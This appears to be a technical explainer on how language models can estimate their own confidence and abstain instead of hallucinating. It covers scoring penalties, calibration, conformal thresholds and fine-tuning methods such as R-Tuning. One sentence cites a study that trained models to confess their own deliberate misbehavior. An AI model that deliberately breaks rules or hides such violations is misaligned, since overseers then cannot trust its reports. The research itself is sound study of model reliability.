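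One way to measure wrong answers is to take the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly rather than abstaining. This rate can be very high even for a model that makes few mistakes. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a rate of 100%, because the only question it didn't answer correctly was one it answered wrongly.

This last rate can also rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 40, which gives a rate of 33%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 10. The rate doubles to 67%, although the model makes the same errors as before.

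The gap is also large for a stronger model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult factual questions. The model was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. These wrong answers make up 31% of the questions it attempted and 68% of those it didn't answer correctly.

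AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalizes confident wrong answers, measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The Substack newsletter karozieminski reports rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. If GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions correctly, a rate of 86% would mean that it was wrong on 43% of all questions, not that 86% of its answers were false.

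The Decoder, a news site, reports that Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rose to 50% because the model answers more often when it is unsure. That figure probably comes from the same benchmark. If so, it is also a poor measure of how often a user would receive a false answer. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Readers can then calculate all three rates and the score at any penalty.

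### Who should set the threshold

A test designer can set the same penalty for every question, as Anthropic does with its "net score", the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. A right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, so L is 1 and the threshold is 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider a 50% threshold arguably better than 0% but not suitable everywhere. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, but a false capacity limit for an elevator could be dangerous.

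The choice of penalty can decide which of two similar models looks better. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, which reports its safety and performance tests, compares it with the earlier Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without outside sources. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, was slightly lower, so the extra errors slightly outnumbered the extra correct answers. Mythos 5.1 scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty. A penalty of one point per wrong answer puts Mythos 5 slightly ahead, and a penalty of three points would widen its lead.

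A separate threshold for each application fits the stakes better, and the business that deploys a model often knows those stakes better than its developer does. But even within one application, some errors can do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues note that overstating the capacity on an elevator sign is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. Understating the capacity would presumably also be less dangerous than overstating it, yet a single penalty treats both errors alike.

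OpenAI (2025) leaves much of this judgement to the model. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The Model Spec tells the model to express more uncertainty when an error could cause serious harm, and by default to use phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages. It ranks the five outcomes but gives no values for them. With hedged answers left out, its ranking matches that of the net score for any penalty above 0. The ranking therefore rules out right-or-wrong grading, where the penalty is 0, but allows the confidence threshold for answering to be 1% or 99%.

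Allowing hedged answers creates a second threshold. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, an abstention 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −3. A hedged answer then beats an abstention when its chance of being right is above about 38%, and a confident answer beats a hedged one above about 93%. Between those thresholds, the model should answer but signal doubt. Without the option to hedge, it should abstain below 75%. Tests that score only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can't reward hedging, and Kalai and colleagues would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

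The Model Spec also treats some abstentions as better than others. For a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, OpenAI approves of asking for the name of the medication and rejects both "I can't answer that" and a guess that it is ibuprofen. For a hard mathematics problem, it rejects both "This question is too hard for me" and a confident wrong solution. It grades an honest report of failed attempts and a flawed solution that flags a doubtful assumption as equally minor issues, although the ranking puts no answer above a hedged wrong one.

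The prompt can also state the threshold. Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for a question that states how errors and abstentions will be scored. For the net score, the prompt could say that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Nobody then has to guess how serious the test designer considers an error, and the same model can serve applications with different stakes.

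However, users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone asking about a drug dose expects the model to recognize the danger of a wrong answer without being told the penalty for one. Kalai and colleagues accept that a test with suitable but unstated penalties could measure this ability, though they consider it hard to assess different harms. A stated threshold is therefore most useful when a developer can include it in an application's instructions, or when a test needs to measure how well a model knows its own limits separately from how well it judges the stakes.

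The model also needs a good estimate of p, whoever sets the threshold. Suppose a model estimates that each of its answers has an 80% chance of being right, but the true figure is 60%. At a penalty of 3, it will answer every question because 80% is above the 75% threshold, and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. With an accurate estimate, it would have abstained and lost nothing.

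## Reading a model's uncertainty and withholding weak answers

The rule for abstaining depends on p, the chance that the model's answer is right, which nobody can observe directly. Developers estimate p from the probabilities the model computes, what it writes about its own answer, how much its answers vary, or the activity inside its network.

### Answer probability

The probability a model assigns to its own answer is the signal that takes the least extra computation, because the software already calculates it while generating the text. It works best on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter.

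With free-form answers, the model divides its probability among phrasings such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Long answers also get low probabilities whatever they contain. Ten tokens at 90% each have a combined probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length, but in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024), it never did better than the raw probability.

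### Asking the model about its answer

A developer can also show the model its answer and ask whether it is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of this method at Anthropic on base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The prompt gave a question and a proposed answer, then offered "True" and "False" as lettered options. The researchers' measure, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the "True" option. Computing it takes one short extra query.

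Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for most answers and was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own attempts first also clearly improved results on short answers, but helped less with code and worked mathematics solutions. For the question of who was the third US president, for example, the prompt listed James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington, and then asked whether Monroe was correct.

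An even simpler method is for the model to state its confidence in words, writing "80% sure" or "I think" next to its answer. This takes a few tokens and works through any chat window. Tian and co-authors (2023) asked chat models for their confidence, and Yona and colleagues list that study among those that obtained well-calibrated scores. Everyday wording is less informative. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a measure of how closely a model's wording follows its internal confidence, where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Training can make the wording follow internal confidence more closely.

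### Agreement among samples

A model is more likely to be right when it gives the same answer every time than when its answers vary. To measure agreement, Nakkiran and colleagues grouped 50 samples per question by meaning, usually with a language model's help. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared the model's default answer with ten more samples and counted the matches.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and co-authors (2024) developed into a hallucination detector, uses the same groups but measures how widely the answers spread:

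H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of probability in group i. The entropy is 0 if all samples agree and rises with the number of competing answers. Yona and colleagues report that the entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that entropy describes the whole spread of answers, whereas a system has to decide whether to give one particular answer. If 16 of 20 samples agree and the other four each give a different answer, the entropy is 0.78. If the samples split ten to ten between two answers, the entropy is only 0.69. A rule that withholds answers when entropy is high would therefore withhold the answer with 80% support before one with 50%. Using the share of samples in the largest group instead avoids this problem.

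Sampling takes a lot of compute. Comparing every pair among k responses takes on the order of k² extra queries. Comparing only the default answer with the others takes about k, and asking the model in a single prompt how many of the others match it takes one. The model must also generate the k responses, although some systems generate several anyway.

Agreement also misses any error that the model repeats consistently, and it can understate reliability. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often led the other answers by only a modest margin.

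### Signals inside the network

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the model's answer is right. Running it adds almost no computation, but the developer needs access to the activations and a set of questions with graded answers.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor, called P(IK) for "I know", that estimates whether a model will get a question right before it answers. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They then trained the whole model on these labels, including an added output layer, rather than only training a probe on a fixed network.

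P(IK) worked well on the kind of question used to train it. When trained only on trivia, it had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on a story-completion task, where it gave low scores to almost everything. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training set raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.853.

Such a predictor might learn only which questions are hard in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predictor was somewhat better at forecasting its own model's results than the other model's, which suggests that its forecasts depend partly on what its own model has learned.

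Researchers have also found parts of this signal without training a classifier on right and wrong answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando and co-authors used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many features that often match recognizable concepts. Some features became active for athletes, films and other entities that the model could recall facts about, and others for entities it could not. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the model refuse questions about famous people, while strengthening the "known" ones made it invent details about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the features also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training probably used a distinction already present from pretraining.

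Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and "known entity" features suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented name. The circuit fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. Failure to recognize an entity is therefore a useful reason to abstain, but recognition is weak evidence that a specific answer is right.

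| Signal | Extra work per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | None | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | One short query, plus any comparison samples | Token probabilities |
| Verbal confidence | A few tokens | Text only |
| Agreement with ten samples | Ten responses and one to ten comparisons | Text, and token probabilities for some versions |
| Probe | Almost none once trained | Activations and graded examples |

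### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of post-training on these signals widely known. It plotted answer probability against accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and post-training significantly worsened the match. GPT-4 did not become less knowledgeable in the process, since its average score on the multiple-choice sections of a set of exams was 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after.

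Good calibration in base models was fairly new. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested whether the answer probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated, and concluded that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no". Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest base models were well calibrated, provided that the prompt labelled the answer options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

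Post-trained models also differ in how well their probabilities match their accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two OpenAI models on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, the answer was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with that probability were right 55% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence because it rewards the best response rather than accurate probabilities. Suppose that, given a model's evidence, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. Giving A a probability of 70% minimizes cross-entropy, but if each right answer earns a point, giving A 100% maximizes the expected reward. The model's confidence then exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points, and repeated samples all give A.

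The 2025 measurements fit this explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one family: the base model Mistral-7B, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version that then went through direct preference optimization, a form of preference training. The supervised fine-tuned model, trained with the same loss as in pretraining, stayed better calibrated than the preference-trained model, which was significantly miscalibrated. Across more than 650 evaluations, miscalibrated post-trained models were typically overconfident. Among base models that answered directly, more accurate models were not better calibrated, and even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

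Written reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. Post-trained models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on competition problems. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model can match its confidence to its accuracy only if it can predict its own answer before it starts writing, which it can't do on a hard problem.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also reports that Llama-3.1-8B is well calibrated on MMLU before post-training, while several post-trained versions are significantly overconfident. Its method uses the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence, and it beat the alternatives under all four prompt templates tested. These comparisons mostly involve open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about the largest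 commercial systems.

Simply raising a model's temperature sometimes works too. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. On a two-option question, that temperature turns a confidence of 96% into 78%. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature can't fix. In the example above, a second question on which answer A has a 95% chance of being right would also end up at 100%, and no rescaling could then show which answer is weaker.

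### Equal calibration, different value

Rescaling changes a model's confidence scores but not how its answers rank by confidence, at least on two-option questions. Deciding which answers to withhold depends on that ranking. Two hypothetical models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly show how much the ranking matters.

The uniform model, taken from Yona and colleagues' example, gives every answer a confidence of 60%. The selective model gives 60 answers a confidence of 90%, of which 54 are right, and the other 40 a confidence of 15%, of which 6 are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the uniform model has an AUROC of 0.5 and the selective model has an AUROC of 0.875.

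| | Uniform model | Selective model |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy at L = 1 | Answer all 100 | Answer 60 |
| Score at L = 1 | 20 | 48 |
| Best policy at L = 3 | Answer none | Answer 60 |
| Score at L = 3 | 0 | 36 |

At a penalty of 3, the uniform model gains nothing from its 60 right answers, because it gives them the same confidence as its 40 wrong ones. A calibration score would rate the two models equally. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower scores are better, and the uniform model scores 0.24 while the selective one scores 0.105.

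Overconfidence does little harm if answers that are more likely to be right still get higher scores and the developer can experiment to choose the score below which the system withholds an answer. If answers scored at 96% are right 55% of the time in testing, the system can treat a score of 96% as 55%.

### Setting the threshold on held-out data

A developer can choose a threshold by testing the model on questions that have known answers and were not used in training. The developer records each answer's confidence score and whether the answer was right, then picks the lowest threshold that keeps wrong answers within a limit, such as 10% of all questions. If there are few test questions, the model may happen to do unusually well on them, which makes the threshold too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used this method with ten held-out questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and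 a limit of 10%. The error rate on new questions averaged 12.8%.

Their alternative, conformal abstention, adds a small safety margin. With n held-out questions, it takes the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers given + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 questions and a limit of 10%, the threshold can let through at most nine wrong answers. With 15 questions and a limit of 5%, even zero errors gives 1/16, or 6.25%, so the system has to abstain on every question.

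The proof adds the new question to the n held-out ones and uses the lowest threshold that keeps the share of wrong answers at or below α across all n + 1. If every order of the questions is equally likely, the new one is no more likely than the others to be among the errors, so its chance of receiving a wrong answer is at most α. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the model will get the new question wrong, so the extra 1 in the formula counts it as an error. This can raise the threshold but never lower it, and a higher threshold never adds errors.

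Exchangeability is the statistical term for the assumption about order. The assumption holds if the held-out questions and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. It fails if a developer sets the threshold on trivia and users ask about medicine, or if the topics change over time. A new version of the model also needs a new threshold, because its scores and errors will differ.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets and over questions. A particular held-out set can produce a threshold that lets through too many errors, and the error rate can be far above the limit on one subject if it is below the limit on others. A guarantee that holds for 95% of held-out sets needs a wider margin. With 800 questions, that margin is about 4.3 percentage points using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, compared with about 0.1 for the average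 guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only errors that the grader detects. On Temporal Sequences, a set of scheduling puzzles with some long answers, the automatic grader disagreed with manual checks in 4 of 100 cases. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the true error rate there could be up to five percentage points higher than measured.

Their TriviaQA results show the downside a limit can have. They tested a 2023 version of Google's Gemini Pro, used the expected number of matches among ten samples as the signal, and set the threshold with 800 held-out questions. The counts below are calculated from the published error and abstention rates.

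| Per 100 questions | Limit of 20% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 74.3 | 27.6 |
| Wrong answers | 14.2 | 7.1 |
| Abstentions | 11.5 | 65.3 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 16% | 20% |

Both settings stayed within their error limits, which are measured over all questions, not just the answered ones. The stricter 10% setting halved the wrong answers but also removed almost two-thirds of the right ones. The share of answers that were wrong therefore rose from 16% to 20%, though this may be chance, since the test set had only about 200 questions. On these figures, the 10% setting is never the best choice, whatever the penalty for an error. The 20% setting scores higher if the penalty is below about 5.2, and answering nothing scores higher than both if it is above that.

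The reason seems to be that the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. When the researchers used a plain count of matching samples instead, a 10% limit on wrong answers made the system abstain on every question. This implies that even requiring all ten samples to match would have let through wrong answers on more than 10% of questions.

Answer probability did better here and took less compute. At the 10% limit, withholding weak answers left 39 right answers and 6 wrong ones per 100 questions. On Temporal Sequences, expected matches did better. With a 5% limit and 3,200 held-out questions, the system abstained on 61% of questions using answer probability and on 33% using expected matches, with similar error rates. A developer therefore has to compare signals on the kind of answer the application will produce.

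### The cost in lost correct answers

Yona and colleagues argue that this loss of right answers is general. In their simulation, cutting the wrong answers from 25 to 5 per 100 questions leaves only 36 of the 75 right ones, and 12% of the answers the model still gives are wrong (5 of 41). Removing each further error also sacrifices more right answers as errors become rarer. The score distributions behind the simulation imply that cutting wrong answers to 10 per 100 questions would lose about 29% of the right answers, and cutting them to 1 per 100 would lose about 85%.

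A model that better separates its right answers from its wrong ones needs to withhold fewer right answers. To reach the 5% target, a model with an AUROC of 0.85 would withhold about 28% of its right answers, and one with 0.95 or more would withhold less than 5%. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

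Yona and colleagues support the argument with results from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. Most leading models rarely abstain and make many errors, while those with fewer errors abstain often and answer fewer questions correctly. None combines high accuracy with few errors. They also cite Joglekar and co-authors (2025), who trained models to confess their own misbehavior. The models learned to report deliberate violations, but the training did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues think a model can't report an error that its internal state doesn't represent.

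The AUROC figures are more direct evidence of whether models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The SimpleQA Verified results show how often models abstain, which also depends on how they were trained. If right-or-wrong grading had pushed a model towards guessing, it would look the same on that plot even if it had an excellent internal signal.

In the simulation, abstaining gives up 39 right answers to prevent 20 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does good. Abstaining is therefore the right choice for a service that advises on drug doses, but probably not for a quiz app.

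Another reply is that the information exists inside the network and researchers need better ways to extract it. Yona and colleagues consider this search valuable but doubt that one internal representation of truth covers every rare fact. They cite several studies in which probes transferred poorly to new kinds of question. Results for P(IK) give some support to both sides. Its AUROC reached 0.987 on arithmetic after training on arithmetic but fell close to chance on an unfamiliar task. Yona and colleagues present the limit on discrimination as a conjecture, and no one has proved that a better signal is impossible.

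They propose giving doubtful answers with a suitable hedge instead of withholding them. The model's wording must then reflect how consistently it gives the same answer. This is easier to check than whether the answer is true, because researchers can sample more answers and see how often they contradict the first. However, hedging of this kind does not flag errors that the model repeats consistently, and it is little use to software that must either act on an answer or reject it.

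A system with a search tool can look up answers it would otherwise withhold. It still needs a confidence signal to decide when to search and how far to trust the results. Studies cited by Yona and colleagues find that current search agents use their tools more often than necessary.

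## Fine-tuning on the limits of what a model knows

A confidence filter leaves the model unchanged. A developer can instead train the model to abstain. The simplest way is supervised fine-tuning on questions paired with either an answer or "I don't know". The hard part is deciding which questions to pair with which response.

### The mismatch argument

The usual source for this problem is a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*. Suppose a training example asks for a minor novelist's birthday and gives the correct date. If the model learned the date in pretraining, the example teaches it to report a fact it knows. If it didn't, the example mainly teaches it to produce a date whenever someone asks for a birthday. The opposite mistake is to train the model to answer "I don't know" because the person writing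 the example didn't know the date. If the model does know the date, it then learns to withhold it.

The right target therefore depends on the model, and a dataset that suits one model can harm another. Training a small model on a larger model's answers is risky because the larger model has learned many facts that the smaller one hasn't.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made the argument more precise. A model that can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions can still lower its loss by giving the same spread of responses to all of them, which they call a "blind guess". In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess copies the mix of targets in the unfamiliar training examples. The model therefore invents a name or a date if those targets are all names and dates, and abstains if they are all "I don't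 know".

To test this, they sampled 12 answers to each TriviaQA question from the base model Llama 2 7B and used the number of wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model, which differed only in their targets:

- The first copy trained on the correct answer to every question. It gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
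- The second trained on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and on correct answers for the rest. It abstained more and more as the test questions became less familiar.
- The third saw "I don't know" just as often, but on randomly chosen questions. Its abstentions did not depend on how familiar a test question was.

The results from the third copy rule out the simplest remedy, adding some admissions of ignorance to the data without checking what the model knows. A multiple-choice version of the experiment showed that a model can copy its targets quite literally. When the correct option on every unfamiliar training question was B or C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions drifted towards an even split between B and C, whichever option was correct.

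### What new facts do to old ones

Training on unknown facts can also damage answers that the model used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this in PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted questions into four categories by how reliably the model already answered them correctly. To do this, they used ten prompts with different worked examples for each question, and took the model's default answer and 16 random samples from each prompt, for 170 answers per question. They then fine-tuned the model on one category at a time, with equally large training sets, and tested it on new questions from all four.

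| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Test accuracy, stopping early | Test accuracy, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Default answer always right | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Default answer sometimes right | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only random samples ever right | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

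Stopping early means ending training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, which here happened after 5 to 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. The model learned unknown facts slowly, so most of the loss in accuracy came late in training. When trained only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stop and 55.8% after 50 epochs. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave a better overall result than training on only the best-known facts, and the best of any category, because it improved accuracy on facts the model recalled unreliably.

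In training sets that mixed known and unknown facts, a simple formula fitted test accuracy well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set that consists of known examples the model has learned to answer, and u is the corresponding share for unknown examples. Learning the unknown half of an evenly mixed set should therefore lower accuracy by about 4 points. With that mix, accuracy fell from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Filtering out the unknown examples prevented most of the decline. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 also kept their instruction-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

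Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in the newer open models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained the models on 8,000 well-known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested them on well-known facts outside the training set. In the smallest model, accuracy on those facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained no unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

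The two studies disagree about the cause. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman's argument predicts. Kaplan and colleagues blame interference between similar facts. To test the two explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million with identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. A habit of answering without knowledge should form in both cases, so it would not explain the difference.

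In their simplified mathematical account, the model stores a fact by linking an internal representation of its subject to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then also changes the score of "Greece" as the answer for Milan:

change in score = learning rate × push towards "Greece" × overlap(Bergadena, Milan)

The overlap is the dot product of the two places' representations. Names with one or two random pieces had intermediate overlaps with real cities and reduced accuracy by intermediate amounts. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixed names, and 10.3 for realistic names.

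This is good evidence about why models forget, but it leaves much of Schulman's argument intact. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model previously answered that question correctly, so their test can't show whether fine-tuning also teaches a model to guess on questions it could never answer. Kang and colleagues' three copies are more direct evidence that it does. A model could both forget facts and learn to guess in the same training run.

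Most of the 15-point loss from forgetting can also be prevented. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one epoch on known facts, then penalized the model during later training if its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. This technique, self-distillation, cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Updating only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts. Both methods also reduced forgetting on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

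### Building abstention data for one model

If the right target depends on the model, the developer has to test the model before writing the targets:

1. Ask the model each training question several times.
2. Grade every answer against a reference.
3. Choose a cut-off for the share of right answers.
4. Write the correct answer as the target for questions at or above the cut-off, and "I don't know" for the rest.

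The hypothetical batch below has ten samples per question. The last four rows assume that the trained model follows its labels and answers correctly as often as its samples did.

| Question | Right samples | Cut-off 10% | Cut-off 50% | Cut-off 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 10 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Year of a famous treaty | 8 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Birthplace of a known scientist | 6 | Answer | Answer | Abstain |
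| Director of a minor film | 3 | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |
| District of a small village | 1 | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |
| Birthday of a private person | 0 | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
| Expected right answers | | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Expected wrong answers | | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Score at L = 1 | | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Score at L = 3 | | −3.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The best cut-off is the confidence threshold from the scoring rule, which is 50% when the error penalty L is 1 and 75% when L is 3. Training builds this cut-off into the model, so an application with a different penalty would need new labels and another round of fine-tuning.

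Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If the model's true success rate on the scientist's birthplace is 60%, it has about a one-in-six chance of getting fewer than five right out of ten, which would change the label at the 50% cut-off. On multiple-choice questions, a model that guesses blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a 10% cut-off would label many guesses as knowledge.

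Gekhman and colleagues used a very low cut-off, replacing the target with "I don't know" only where none of the 170 answers was right, in a training set that was half known and half unknown. At the early stop, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and was right on 61.8% of those. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 right and 22 wrong answers, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. If a right answer gains one point, the relabeled model outscores the ordinary one when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.2 points. Above about 1.6 points, a model that never answers outscores the relabeled model, because the low cut-off leaves many doubtful answers in the training targets. Relabeling also prevented most of the damage from longer training. After 50 epochs, accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8%.

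### R-Tuning

The best-known version of this recipe is refusal-aware instruction tuning, or R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They ask the model each training question once and compare its answer with the reference. Questions with matching answers go in the "certain" set, and the rest go in the "uncertain" set.

Every training example then consists of the question, the correct answer, the prompt "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and a closing phrase, which is "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain one. Training counts the loss on the answer and the closing phrase, but not on the question. After training, the model answers a question, then receives the same prompt followed by "I am" and completes the sentence.

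This form of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer as a target even for questions the model got wrong. If Schulman is right, training on those answers still teaches the model to guess, and the user's only warning is the final phrase. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with an expression of uncertainty, and later papers often use "R-Tuning" to mean training on such "I don't know" targets.

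A third variant sorts the questions without reference answers. It samples ten answers to each question, computes their entropy and marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as uncertain. It did better than the original in 8 of 12 comparisons. But half the questions always get "I am unsure", even if the model knows 90% of the answers.

Zhang and colleagues scored the results by average precision, which is 100% when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. On MMLU subjects included in training, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 68.9% with R-Tuning and 51.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 25.0% and 24.2%. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure only how well the model chooses when to abstain.

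In a later study, *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied R-Tuning to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also took each original model and used semantic entropy to withhold its least certain answers, so that it answered the same share of questions as its R-Tuned version. Filtering gave a lower error rate among the answers in all nine combinations of model and question set, averaging 23.6% against 29.0% for R-Tuning. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where both versions answered 60% of the questions, the error rates were 8.6% with filtering and 18.9% with R-Tuning.

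Semantic entropy needs several samples per question, while R-Tuning does not after training. But a probe, which needs only one answer, also had a lower average error rate than R-Tuning, at 24.8%. On these models, a filter would therefore have handled abstention better than R-Tuning, and developers can change a filter's threshold without retraining.

### Stale labels, surface cues and new subjects

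The labels describe what the model knew when it produced the samples, and fine-tuning changes what it knows. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, the model lost about 15 points of accuracy on well-known facts during training, so some questions labeled "answer" would have become questions it should decline. The original R-Tuning format also has the opposite problem. It trains the model on answers marked "I am unsure", and if the model learns them, it will express doubt about facts it now knows. Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained for a single epoch, which probably limits this problem because models learn unknown facts slowly.

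Each new version of a model also needs new samples, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues list among the method's drawbacks. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the answers the model gives during training.

Adding a search tool also changes which questions the system can answer. If a fact is missing from the model's parameters but present in the retrieved documents, "I don't know" is the wrong training target. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore sets targets according to what the model and the documents provide together.

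Even when the training labels are accurate, a model may learn which kinds of questions tend to be labeled "I don't know" without using what it knows. If most training questions about villages have that label and most about capitals have answers, the model can predict the label from the word "village" alone. Using the same wording to ask about subjects the model knows and subjects it doesn't would make this shortcut less useful. A similar shortcut may explain why Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) predictor transferred poorly from trivia to story completion.

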